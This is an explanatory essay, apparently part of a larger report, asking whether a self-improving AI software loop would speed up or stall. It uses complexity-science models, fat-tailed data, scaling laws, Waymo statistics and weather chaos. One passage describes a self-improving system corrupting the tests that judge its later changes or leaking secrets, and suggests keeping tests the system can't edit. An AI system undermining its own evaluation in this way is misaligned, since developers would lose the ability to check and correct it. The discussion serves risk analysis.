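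Returns diminish this severely only if tries arrive at a steady rate. If the total number of tries doubles every month, ln n rises by 0.69 every month, and new bests arrive at a constant rate. Krug divides the tries into batches. If each batch has *a* times as many tries as the last, the chance that a batch contains a new best settles at (a − 1)/a, which is one half when the batches double. The idea comes from the statistician Yang, who tried in 1975 to explain Olympic records. Yang estimated that the population grew by 8 percent between Games, which gives only about a 7 percent chance of a new record in each event. Real records fell much more often, so Yang concluded that they were "not due mainly to the increase in population" (quoted in *On the records*, 2017). The athletes were also getting better. Krug describes a later model in which average performance rises steadily and records keep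 falling at a constant rate even if the number of athletes never changes.

A software loop has a fixed stock of chips, so it can run more tries in a given time only by using its own gains to speed them up. For ln n to rise by one, the total number of tries has to grow about 2.7-fold. Each new best must therefore make later tries about 2.7 times faster, or the wait for the next one gets longer. A 1 percent speedup is far too small, so a loop that relied on blind tries and small gains would slow down quickly.

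The record law doesn't determine how large the gains are. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 1,000 tries averages 0.999, and any number of further tries can add only about another 0.001. But if the chance of a score above x is 1/x, the best of 1,000 tries is typically around 1,000, and the best of a million is around a million. If the score is a speedup, blind search could then find one large enough to just about offset the number of tries it took.

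The law also assumes that the searcher learns nothing, so its millionth try is no better informed than its first. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the blogger niplav, assumes instead that a better program searches a wider area. The program moves around an artificial mountain range where height stands for intelligence, and the higher it is, the larger the region it can search for a still higher point. Nine of the 14 runs had sudden jumps after the first step. In one run the program went from 11 to 79, 173 and 246 in three moves, then gained only the 0.1 percent per round that niplav had added to represent growing resources. niplav acknowledges that real algorithms aren't arranged like a mountain range, and ran each setting only once. Still, the model shows how a searcher can escape local peaks by getting better at searching, and how its progress can suddenly stop when it finds no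 higher point.

### Design complexity and falling costs

The case where the chance of a score above x is 1/x follows from simple assumptions: a part's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 dollar, and the score is the number of parts a dollar buys. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, by McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009; published in a journal in 2011), starts from this case and examines what happens when parts depend on each other. All four researchers had positions at the Santa Fe Institute.

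In their model, a technology has n components, and its cost is the sum of theirs. A component can be a physical part or a step such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do with a forklift or a conveyor belt. Changing one component affects d components, itself and d − 1 others. Each try works as follows:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for all d components that it affects.
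3. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

With d = 1, the chance that a new cost beats the current cost c is simply c. With a larger d, several costs have to come out low together, and the chance falls like c^d. A technology that has become half as expensive is therefore 2^d times less likely to improve on the next try. Working this out gives the formula

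cost ∝ (number of tries)^(−α), where α = 1/(γd).

γ measures how rare cheap versions of a single component are, and it equals 1 when all costs are equally likely. In that case, halving the cost takes twice as many total tries if d is 1, eight times as many if d is 3, and about a thousand times as many if d is 10.

The exponent does not depend on the number of components. A machine with 1,000 parts takes longer to settle into the pattern than one with ten, but if d is the same, its cost eventually falls along an equally steep curve. A skeptic's case about AI systems therefore has to rest on how many other things a change disturbs, rather than on the millions of lines of code.

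In real designs this number varies from part to part. A part can be improved by changing it or by changing another part that affects it, and the easiest of these changes is the one that disturbs the fewest parts. The bottleneck is the part whose easiest change disturbs the most parts. That number of parts, which McNerney and colleagues call the design complexity d*, replaces d in the formula. If there is a single bottleneck, progress comes in jumps separated by long pauses.

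The historical data fit the shape of the curve. McNerney and colleagues fit power laws to the costs of coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors. They also cite earlier research in which cost typically fell 20 percent with every doubling of cumulative production, which is what the formula gives if γd is 3. But they did not measure the design complexity of any of these technologies, so the fits don't test the predicted effect of complexity, which is the part of the theory that matters here. Cumulative production is also only a stand-in for the number of tries.

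Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, ran the first such test, on 27 technologies whose performance improved by between 3 and 65 percent a year. They counted six words and word stems that tend to signal a conflict between parts, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", in about 100 highly cited patents for each technology, because measuring dependencies directly would have meant interviewing engineers about every product. Technologies with fewer of these words improved faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count. More than two thirds of the variation remains unexplained, and counting words is a crude way to measure d. But the relationship was positive in all 20 random subsets of 14 technologies that they checked, so a few outliers probably don't explain it.

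The exponent α is the number of times the cost halves for each doubling of cumulative tries, so it is closely related to the returns parameter r for AI software. Suppose the product is the search process itself, so that halving its cost makes tries twice as fast. If γd is 3, the typical value, each halving takes eight times as many tries as the last at twice the speed, and so four times as long. The loop would keep slowing down but never stop. If γd is 1, the halvings come at a steady pace, and the loop accelerates only if γd is below 1.

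This is the best support for diminishing returns that I know of from Santa Fe, but it depends heavily on the tries being random. McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer should do better by using knowledge of science and of past designs. They also note that γ partly reflects how good the inventors are. A fixed γ is a reasonable simplification for coal plants, whose engineers don't get smarter every time a plant gets cheaper, but it is a strange assumption for a system that produces better inventors.

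### Modular designs

Engineers can also reduce d by dividing a design into modules, so that a change within one module doesn't affect the others. If a redesign cuts d from 6 to 2 and γ is 1, halving the cost takes 4 times as many tries instead of 64 times as many.

A rugged landscape, too, is an obstacle only for someone who doesn't know how it is built. Hwang and colleagues describe a version of the NK model in which the parts form separate blocks, each with its own random landscape. Suppose there are 100 parts in 20 blocks of five, so that each block has 32 possible designs. An engineer who knows where the blocks are can test every version of every block in 640 tries and be certain of finding the best overall design. Without that knowledge, she has to search the same landscape as a single space of about 10^30 designs with, on average, about 350 trillion local peaks.

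Not every technology can be divided up like this. Basnet and Magee report the engineer Daniel Whitney's argument that chips are easier to divide than machines because they process information at very low power, which lets designers isolate each component electrically from the next. A jet engine or a car transmits large amounts of power, so its parts must match each other to work efficiently, and they produce heat and vibration that other parts have to withstand. Weight limits also lead designers to give one part several functions.

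Technologies also tend to become more complex over time. *Using structural diversity to measure the complexity of technologies* finds that, by its measure, the median complexity of 655 technologies rose in most years between 1980 and 2015, and that complex technologies involve more research and development. Rising complexity could slow improvement unless somebody works to keep designs simple. Commenting on the McNerney paper in MIT News, the economist Koen Frenken recommends that companies spend research money on simplifying existing technologies as well as on inventing new ones.

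### Software and neural networks

Some software is very modular. A faster matrix multiplication routine that returns the same results can replace the old one without any change to the rest of the program, so d is close to 1. Other changes are harder to isolate. Routines share a limited amount of fast memory, and programmers write code that relies on quirks of other people's code. Bottlenecks also appear as the easy parts improve. If a routine takes 60 percent of the running time, even an infinitely fast replacement makes the whole program only 2.5 times faster.

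The weights of a neural network are not modular in this sense. Later layers work on the output of earlier ones, so changing a weight near the input can affect nearly everything after it. McNerney's formula suggests that developers would get nowhere if they had to improve a network by redrawing random groups of weights. Training works despite this interdependence, using calculated changes instead of random ones. For each batch of examples, it calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and then adjusts all the weights together.

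When a software loop searches by trial and error, it mostly varies the recipe, which includes the training method, the data, the network's layout and the surrounding program. Only some of these parts depend strongly on each other. Faster low-level code rarely interferes with better data, but the best learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, depends on the size of the network and on how many examples it processes at once, so changing one setting often means retuning others. Basnet and Magee's results don't help much here because the technologies they name, from aircraft to MRI scanners, are nearly all physical, so any value of d for AI research is a guess.

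An AI system could also lower d on purpose by rewriting its own code into cleaner modules. McNerney and colleagues leave this out because their model keeps the pattern of dependencies fixed.

### Increasing returns and recombination

Other well-known Santa Fe work is about growth that feeds on itself. In the podcast interview *Network Effects, Origin Stories, and the Evolution of Tech* (Arthur, Andreessen and Chokshi, 2018), W. Brian Arthur explains the most famous example, the rivalry between the video recorder formats VHS and Betamax in the early 1980s. Small accidents gave VHS a slight lead, so rental stores stocked more VHS tapes, which led more people to buy VHS recorders. VHS took over the market, although Arthur considers Betamax the better product.

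These are increasing returns to adoption, not to research. They could matter for a company whose better AI attracts customers, whose payments then fund more chips, but a strict software loop excludes new chips. In Arthur's theory, a market can also lock in to an inferior product, which is something like being stuck on a local peak. An AI industry that has built all its tools around one type of network could get stuck in the same way.

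Arthur's idea that new technologies are combinations of existing ones is more relevant. Ten building blocks can form 45 pairs, and 100 can form 4,950. Each invention adds a block, so the number of possible inventions grows faster than the number of actual ones. Somebody still has to test the combinations, and most are presumably useless.

Useful intermediate steps greatly reduce the number of tests a search needs. Suppose there are 100 blocks and the goal is one particular sequence of four. A blind search may have to test up to 100 million sequences. If the first pair and the second pair are each useful on their own, a searcher can find both by testing the 10,000 possible pairs, add them as new blocks, and find the full sequence in about 10,000 more tests. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) reports that Arthur and Wolfgang Polak found a similar pattern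 when they evolved logic circuits in a computer simulation, where complex circuits appeared only if circuits of intermediate complexity had appeared first. Recombination therefore helps a self-improving system most in fields where half-finished ideas already have measurable value, such as speeding up code, where each partial speedup can be timed.

In contrast to the complexity catastrophe, variety is an advantage in Kauffman's theory of the origin of life. He proposed that life began with an autocatalytic set, a collection of molecules in which each molecule's formation is sped up by another member, so that the whole collection keeps producing itself from simple ingredients. Suppose a given molecule has a one-in-a-million chance of speeding up a given reaction. With 1,000 kinds of molecule, hardly any reaction has a catalyst. With ten million kinds, nearly every reaction has several, and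 a self-sustaining set is almost bound to exist. There is a threshold between the two, much like k = 1 in Yudkowsky's reactor.

By analogy with sets of molecules that reproduce themselves, AI tools that help make other tools might become self-sustaining once there are enough of them. But the chemical argument assumes that the chance of a useful interaction stays the same as the number of molecules grows, and nobody has shown that this holds for research tools. A set of molecules can also keep reproducing itself without getting better at anything.

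### Cities and ever faster innovation

Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West of the Santa Fe Institute and three colleagues looked for increasing returns in data on cities. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, found that many quantities grow as a power of a city's population N, with an exponent β:

| Quantity | β | Effect of doubling the population |
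|---|---|---|
| New patents (US) | 1.27 | 2.4 times as many |
| Total wages (US) | 1.12 | 2.2 times as much |
| Total housing (US) | 1.00 | twice as much |
| Gasoline stations (US) | 0.77 | 1.7 times as many |

They then asked what happens if a city uses its resources to grow. Suppose that the resources are Y₀N^β, that it takes R to maintain one person for a unit of time and that it takes E to add one. Then

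dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N.

If β is below 1, maintenance eventually takes up all the resources and growth stops at a fixed size, as it does in animals. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1 and the city starts large enough, growth is faster than exponential, and in the model the population becomes infinite at a finite date.

Growth can't continue this way because resources run out. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that the city then stagnates and collapses unless a major innovation resets the equation and starts a new cycle. Each cycle begins with a larger population N, and the time until the next crisis is proportional to 1/N^(β − 1), so the innovations have to come faster and faster. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* applies this argument to whole civilizations, as a possible reason why we haven't heard from any others.

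An optimist can use this result to point out that bigger groups are more inventive per person, and a skeptic can reply that the equation shows only that innovations must speed up, not that they will. The required speedup can be small. New York's growth fits the equation with a β of 1.09, and at that value a tenfold larger population shortens the time between innovations by only about 19 percent.

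The evidence for β is weaker than it looks, at least for this purpose. It comes mostly from comparing cities of different sizes at one time, and large cities may have more patents partly because inventive people move there. It is also unclear whether copies of an AI model would benefit from interacting as people do, since they all start with the same knowledge. In a strict software loop, the number of copies can grow only as fast as the compute needed to run each one falls.

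### Which side the Santa Fe work supports

Most results that predict slowing assume that the searcher learns nothing, while most that predict acceleration assume that no essential resource runs short. Neither assumption holds for AI research, because human and AI researchers learn a great deal from failed experiments and never have enough chips to run all the experiments they want.

| Work | What it supports | Under what assumption |
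|---|---|---|
| NK model | Early stalling at mediocre designs | Each part depends on more and more others as designs grow |
| Record law | Slowing, or a steady rate if tries grow exponentially | Tries are blind |
| Design complexity | Slowing without a stop | Tries are random and γd* stays above 1 |
| Arthur on increasing returns | Leaders pulling further ahead | Success brings resources that the loop can use |
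| Arthur on recombination | Acceleration | Intermediate steps are useful and testing keeps up |
| Autocatalytic sets | Self-sustaining growth above a threshold | The chance that one tool helps make another doesn't fall |
| Bettencourt and West on cities | Acceleration with recurring crises | Returns to size persist and innovations arrive in time |

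## Fat-tailed problems and the cost of covering rare cases

Kauffman's and McNerney's models give each design a single score. A real product is used in many situations, and it can work well in the common ones but fail in the rest. This is the basis of premise 4 of the complexity argument, that gains in code do not carry over to the world. People who argue this way use "fat-tailed" in two senses, which lead to different conclusions.

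### Many kinds of case, or events of enormous size

In the first sense, a problem is fat-tailed if it has a great many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a large share of the total. Rank the kinds from most to least common. The tail is fat if the frequency of the kth kind falls only as a power of k:

frequency ∝ k^−(1 + a)

Here *a* is positive, and a smaller *a* means a fatter tail. Word frequencies are a familiar example, with *a* close to zero. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) counted the first 20,469 words of a book and found that more than half of the distinct words appeared only once.

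The second sense is about the sizes of events. The tail is fat if the chance of an event larger than x falls only as a power of x:

P(size > x) ∝ x^−b

Nassim Taleb, the author of *The Black Swan* (2007), made this sense famous. Shapira illustrates it with income, where a few billionaires earn thousands of times more than ordinary people. If b is 1.5, the largest 1 percent of events account for about 22 percent of the total. The share rises to about 66 percent if b is 1.1. The tallest 1 percent of adults account for barely more than 1 percent of all adults' combined height.

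A problem can be fat-tailed in the variety of its cases, in their severity, or in both. Search engines receive a huge variety of rare queries, but a bad answer to any one does little harm. Earthquakes are a single kind of event, but their sizes vary enormously. Driving is fat-tailed in both senses, because drivers meet countless odd situations and a few crashes do most of the damage.

### Casado's help desk

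Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, uses the term in the first sense. In a 2024 interview with Nathan Labenz, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, he pointed out that perhaps 90 percent of Google searches are common ones, but most distinct queries are rare. A system can therefore do well on most of the requests it receives and still fail on most kinds of possible request. Casado added that when a system has to do something new, the task usually comes from the tail.

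His example is a startup whose chatbot answers 90 percent of a company's IT help tickets. An investor finds that 85 percent of all tickets are password resets. So of every 1,000 tickets, the chatbot answers all 850 resets and 50 of the other 150, leaving 100 for people. If a reset takes a person two minutes and any other ticket takes an hour, the chatbot saves only about 44 percent of the work.

Casado expected AI agents to follow the same course. They would quickly learn the easy 80 percent of tasks, and what had looked like exponential growth would flatten into an S-curve. People would then change the environment to suit the machines, as farmers do when they plant strawberries in rows that a picking robot can follow. He thought websites would add the equivalent of lanes and signs for agents. (His further claim that the world is too complex to simulate is a separate argument.)

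Casado's firm invests in AI companies, and he opposed AI regulation. In the interview he concluded from the heavy tail that progress is hard and that nobody should slow it down. His investments and his opposition to regulation are reasons to check his examples, but we can't tell from them which way he might be biased, because investors in AI also profit when people expect a great deal from it.

Labenz agreed that the systems of 2024 came close to expert performance only on routine tasks, but disagreed about whether they could go further. He cited Evo, a model trained only to predict the next letter in DNA sequences from bacteria and the viruses that infect them. Researchers altered a gene and measured how much the model's confidence in the following letters fell. A large drop suggested that the gene was essential to the organism, although nobody had trained the model to recognize essential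 genes. Casado agreed that a model can learn the patterns of one specialized field, but said this doesn't make it general. Labenz then asked what would stop developers from training a single model on many such fields. He also thought that even if progress levels off, the plateau could be well above human ability.

Shapira's best objection is that Casado never explains how to tell whether a case is new. Almost every two-sentence prompt to a chatbot is a sequence of words nobody has typed before, so if new wording makes a case new, chatbots routinely deal with the tail. If a prompt counts as familiar because it resembles earlier ones, someone has to define resemblance, and Casado could always choose a definition that puts whatever AI can do in the common part of the distribution and whatever it can't do in the tail.

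Shapira also points out that people cope with fat tails, and that evolution needed only modest changes to an ape's brain to get there. He expects AI to cross a similar threshold and then solve the rare cases in many fields at once. Humans do prove that rare cases can be handled, but they handle them partly by dividing up the work. A family doctor who sees a strange rash, for example, sends the patient to a dermatologist. People also fail fairly often, as crash statistics show.

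### The price of each halving

How much a fat tail slows progress depends on a. Suppose a system can handle the n most common kinds of case and nothing else. Its failure rate is the combined frequency of all the kinds after the nth, and adding up those frequencies gives

failure rate ∝ n^−a.

With a = 0.5, the figures are:

| Kinds covered | Share of cases that still fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 10 | 24% |
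| 100 | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.77% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.077% |

Ten kinds cover three quarters of all cases, close to Casado's easy 80 percent. After that, each halving of the failure rate requires covering four times as many kinds. The multiple is only two if a is 1, but about a thousand if a is 0.1.

A fat tail means a system must cover many more kinds of cases to become more reliable, but whether progress slows also depends on how fast coverage grows. A team that adds 100 kinds a month needs three months to go from 100 kinds to 400 and halve its failures. The next halving takes 12 months, and the one after that takes 48. But a system that doubles the number of kinds it covers every month halves its failures every two months while the doubling continues.

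Small improvements in reliability can also matter a great deal. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. If each step of a long task has the same small chance of failing, and one failure ruins the task, halving that chance doubles the time horizon.

### Scaling laws

A neural network's error tends to follow a power law, falling as the network's size or the amount of training data grows, in a pattern that closely resembles this arithmetic. Researchers call these patterns neural scaling laws, and fat-tailed data is one of the leading explanations for them.

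Hutter's version is the simplest. His learner remembers the right answer for everything it has seen and fails on anything it hasn't. If there are ten equally common kinds of item, the chance that it has never seen the next one is 0.9^n after n examples, or about half a percent after 50. With a fat tail, the error falls far more slowly:

error ∝ n^(−a/(1 + a))

If a is 0.5, halving the error takes eight times as many examples, because the learner needs to cover four times as many kinds and the rarest of these are one-eighth as common as the rarest it knew before. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, but thinks it captures a true reason for the scaling laws.

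Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied a similar idea to skills. They suppose a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list, and that training adds them in order from most to least useful. If the skills are used with the frequencies in the power law above, and each takes up the same number of the network's weights, the error falls as the network's size raised to the power −a.

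The first test used an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed the power law with a = 0.4. Small networks learned each subtask suddenly, at a particular network size or amount of data, but average performance across all the subtasks improved smoothly. This could explain how AI models acquire abilities abruptly while their overall error follows a predictable curve.

The results for real language models were less clear. Michaud and colleagues used a family of models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion weights. The error in predicting the next word or word fragment fell as the −0.083 power of size for the six smaller models, but the largest didn't fit the curve. Given that exponent, the theory predicts that the frequency of skills falls as the −1.083 power of their rank. To test this, they grouped 10,000 predictions by the parts of the smallest model they seemed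 to rely on. The sizes of the groups fell as roughly the −1.24 power of rank. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in this exponent at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with many others. Most individual predictions also improved gradually over several model sizes, which fits the theory only if each prediction depends on many skills.

With an exponent of 0.083, halving the average error would take a network about 4,200 times larger. But average error is a poor measure of usefulness. The ability to add large numbers can matter a lot to somebody who needs the answer, yet it hardly affects the average because few texts contain sums.

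Later studies support parts of the explanation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the skill model predicts the effect of network size accurately but usually underestimates how quickly error falls with more training steps. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) analyzed a language model that predicts each word or word fragment from only the previous one. They derived its scaling law from the fat-tailed frequencies of words and fragments, and their curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text.

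*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation. It uses two other properties of text to predict how error falls with more data. These are how quickly the connection between two words weakens with the distance between them, and how much easier the next word becomes to guess when the model sees more of the preceding text. The formula has no adjustable numbers, and it matched two types of language model on two collections of text. This suggests that counting rare skills may not be the right way to explain the effect of data.

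Whatever their cause, the scaling laws describe real diminishing returns. AI has improved for years despite them because developers kept multiplying the chips and data they used. A strict software loop has to increase coverage by learning more from each example and each calculation, and it may run short of examples as well as chips. According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which builds on the skill model, training repeatedly on the same text creates no new rare skills.

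### One skill can cover many cases

These calculations depend on what counts as one kind of case. There are 81 million ways to add two four-digit numbers, and most of them appear rarely or never in any collection of text. They are 81 million rare cases for a learner that memorizes, but a single case for one that has learned to carry digits. Michaud and colleagues use a sum like this as an example of where memorization becomes very inefficient.

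Shapira raised the same difficulty about what counts as new. The size of the tail depends partly on the learner, so nobody can work out an AI system's prospects just by counting the different queries people type. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes both Hutter's and Michaud's theories as based on memorization, and studies data in which small pieces combine into larger ones. Hutter expected generalization to affect the scaling, because a learner would probably change how it groups cases as it saw more data.

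If generalization lets every skill cover the same number of kinds of case, say 1,000, the system needs 1,000 times fewer skills than kinds, but halving the failures still takes four times as many skills when a is 0.5. The increase is smaller if skills combine. Suppose each kind of case requires a pair of skills, one for the subject and one for the type of task, so that 100 of each cover 10,000 kinds. Doubling both numbers covers four times as many kinds, so halving the failures takes only twice as many skills.

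Casado would reply that language models can't do this, because they roughly average over the text they learned from. He said that such averaging gets less accurate where data is rare. That is a reasonable worry about the tail, but averaging doesn't explain how a model could correctly add two numbers it has never seen together. Shapira complains that the theory also made no useful predictions, since nobody could have used it to tell in advance which poems or podcast titles a model could write.

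### Self-driving cars

Casado's main example was driving. Driverless cars seemed close in 2005, when a Stanford team won a US government race for them. Casado said that after about 20 years and nearly $100 billion of investment, AI was better than people at driving in many situations, but the economics were still three times worse than Uber's. Shapira replied that the driver accounts for about 60 percent of the cost of a ride, so driverless cars would easily become cheaper once they worked reliably.

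Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has grown quickly since then. According to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report, its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling about every seven months. Growth has since become less regular. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that rides in California fell by 3 percent in the third quarter, although September was the busiest month so far.

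Waymo's driverless cars have a good safety record. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the company's figures of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million of the earlier miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

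These comparisons come from conditions that favor the cars. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that Waymo's figures exclude freeways and come from cities with practically no snow. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall safety figures can understate edge cases and embarrassing traffic jams, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Still, the figures are strong evidence that a system can become much safer than people at a fat-tailed task without handling every unusual situation on its own.

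Unusual situations still cause problems for Waymo's cars. In May 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities for more than two months because its cars had trouble with construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report. Hubbard also reports that Waymo's cars in California stopped for help from remote staff 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. Collisions fell from 291 to 201 over the same period, even though the cars drove 18 percent farther. So the cars became safer without needing help less often. Remote help is a cheap way to handle unusual cases because one person can look after many cars if each rarely has a problem.

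Casado's claim about money has held up better than his critics expected. Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of several smaller businesses. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) puts their combined third-quarter revenue at $372 million and their operating loss at $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. The loss includes research and expansion into new cities, so it doesn't show whether an additional ride makes money. Some of the costs have little to do with rare cases. Waymo's cars drove almost half of their California miles without a passenger, perhaps because the company had more cars than it needed in a slow summer.

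Driving is a hard test for Casado's opponents because a car can't undo a mistake. A program that writes training code can usually discard a failed attempt and try again. If it succeeds 80 percent of the time and a test reliably catches the failures, it needs 1.25 attempts on average. That success rate would be catastrophic on the road, but it is workable in much of AI research.

### Rare cases inside the loop

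Retrying doesn't help with problems the system can't solve at all. AI research has plenty of unusual problems, such as an error that appears only when thousands of chips run together. If people have to solve them, the speed at which people work limits how fast the system can improve itself.

In a simple model, AI does its share of the research instantly, people do the rest at their usual speed, and each new kind of problem takes the same amount of research for AI to learn. Research goes ten times as fast when AI can do 90 percent of the work and 20 times as fast when it can do 95 percent. Doubling the number of kinds AI covers takes twice as much research as the previous doubling, but with a = 0.5 the research goes only about 1.4 times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so the loop keeps slowing down but never stops.

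If a is 1, the doublings come at a steady pace, and if a is higher, they come faster and faster. Generalization can also keep the pace from slowing. If skills combine in pairs, as in the example above, the pace is steady even when a is 0.5, because doubling the skills covers four times as many kinds and doubles the speed of research. The model leaves out the time experiments take on a fixed stock of chips, and any value of a for AI research is a guess. But the model shows that Casado's observation isn't enough to establish premise 3. He would also need to show that the tail is fat enough, and that AI systems generalize poorly enough, for the work to outgrow the gains.

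### Rare disasters and the limits of testing

Taleb's kind of fat tail causes a different problem, because the events that matter most may never happen during a test. Suppose a change to a program saves $1 every time it runs, but once in 100,000 runs it destroys data worth $1 million. On average, the change loses $9 per run. A test of 10,000 runs has about a 90 percent chance of missing the disaster, in which case it will show a gain of $1 per run. Testers would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the disaster at least once.

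Averages are also unreliable when sizes have a fat tail. For ordinary measurements such as height, four times as much data halves the typical error in the average. If b is 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as much data, and if b is 1.1, it takes about 2,000 times as much. If b is 1 or less, there is no finite average to estimate.

Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately. Americans average roughly 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, or about 3.5 over 271 million, so one or two fatal crashes could completely change the comparison. A software error that affected thousands of cars on the same day would be worse, and years of safe driving wouldn't rule it out.

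A self-improving system runs this risk each time it accepts a change that passed its tests. If each accepted change has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a disastrous flaw that the tests miss, the chance of having accepted at least one such flaw is about 10 percent after 100 changes and 63 percent after 1,000. A faster loop reaches 1,000 changes sooner. Running more of the same tests helps little if they never include the rare circumstances that trigger the flaw.

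How much harm a bad change does depends on whether the damage can spread. If the change ruins a training run, the developers lose the time and computing power spent on it but can go back to the previous version. Going back doesn't help if the flaw has already leaked secrets, damaged systems outside the laboratory or corrupted the tests used to judge later changes. Developers can reduce the risk by trying changes on a small scale first and keeping an independent set of tests that the system can't edit, although both precautions make each generation take longer.

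The sizes of improvements can have a fat tail too. If a failed experiment uses a day of computing and a rare success halves the computing needed for training, most experiments will look like a waste until one saves enough to make up for all the others. A loop that limits its losses can benefit from such a tail, and a few disappointing months would then be weak evidence that its progress was slowing.

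## Predicting and acting in systems too complex to simulate

A driverless car has to act in a world that keeps changing while it decides what to do. Martin Casado thinks this would be an obstacle for AI even if a system had already met every kind of rare case. He argues that acting in the physical world requires simulating it, and that learning from data doesn't reduce the computation needed to simulate complex physics.

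Casado once worked in the nuclear weapons program at Livermore, a US government laboratory. He told Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that researchers in the 1980s and 1990s measured how materials behave under heat and pressure and used the measurements to simulate exploding cars and airplanes hitting buildings. The results were accurate, but each simulation was built for a specific situation. Some people feared at the time that Saddam Hussein would use PlayStations to simulate nuclear weapons. Casado thinks people who expect AI to predict everything are making the same mistake.

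His example of a hard case is the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, in which a dense liquid lies on top of a lighter one and the slightest disturbance grows into a tangle of fingers and swirls. He said that after 30 years of study, researchers know roughly what the tangle will look like but can't predict its details. He expects learned models to need more computation than ordinary simulations, because they have to find the rules in data instead of starting with them. He would change his mind if a learned model could simulate such systems for longer than traditional methods can.

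### Chaos and the two-week limit

Casado said simulation had never forecast the weather beyond about 15 days, and he blamed a lack of computing power. That is only part of the explanation. The atmosphere is also chaotic, so small differences in its starting state grow exponentially until two nearly identical starts lead to unrelated weather.

Suppose errors double every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches a fixed limit, 100 times its starting size. That takes 6.6 doublings, or about 13 days. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately allows another 3.3 doublings, which adds 6.6 days. Adding two months would take measurements about a billion times more accurate, which a faster computer can't provide.

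Chaos is different from computational irreducibility. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole-number part, and repeat. This process is chaotic, because an error of one part in a billion in the starting number makes the answer useless after 30 steps. But it isn't irreducible, because anyone who knows the starting number exactly can skip to step n by multiplying it by 2^n and dropping the whole-number part. If the starting number is 3/11, the numbers repeat every ten steps, so step one million gives 3/11 again.

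In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that turbulent flow could have an even stricter limit. Turbulence contains whirls of many sizes, and the small ones change fastest. Suppose an error in whirls of one size spreads to whirls twice as large in about the time the larger ones take to turn over. In the standard theory of turbulence, halving a whirl's size multiplies this time by about 0.63. If the last step, to the largest whirls, takes a time T, an error that starts in extremely small whirls needs

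T + 0.63T + 0.40T + 0.25T + … ≈ 2.7T

to ruin the whole forecast. The sum is finite, so even nearly perfect measurements can't extend the forecast beyond 2.7T. Removing every error in whirls larger than a thousandth of the largest size already achieves about 99 percent of that. Lorenz's own calculation gave a limit of a few weeks for the largest weather patterns and about an hour for individual clouds. The result depends on small whirls having enough energy, and the real atmosphere matches the simple theory only at some scales.

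### Weather models that learn

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and applies the equations of fluid motion every few minutes of simulated time. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is a neural network that learned from 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and feeds each prediction back in, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, which run in less than a minute on a single specialized chip. GraphCast beat the leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90 percent of 1,380 measures.

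Forecasting agencies soon adopted the approach. In February 2025 ECMWF put its own AI model into regular use, reporting that it was up to 20 percent more accurate and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. The US weather agency, NOAA, followed in December 2025 with a model that uses 0.3 percent of the computing of its physics-based counterpart. NOAA said a version producing many alternative forecasts extended useful predictions by 18 to 24 hours. Physics-based forecasting had taken roughly a decade to gain each extra day. NOAA's new model was better at predicting the paths of tropical storms but worse at predicting their strength.

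Casado's claim that AI is much less efficient than purpose-built simulation code was thus already out of date for weather when he made it in 2024. But the savings need qualifying, because ECMWF's AI model uses a coarser grid than its physics-based model and training takes additional computation. The AI models also depend on physics-based ones, which helped produce the reconstructions of past weather they learned from and usually supply the starting state for each forecast.

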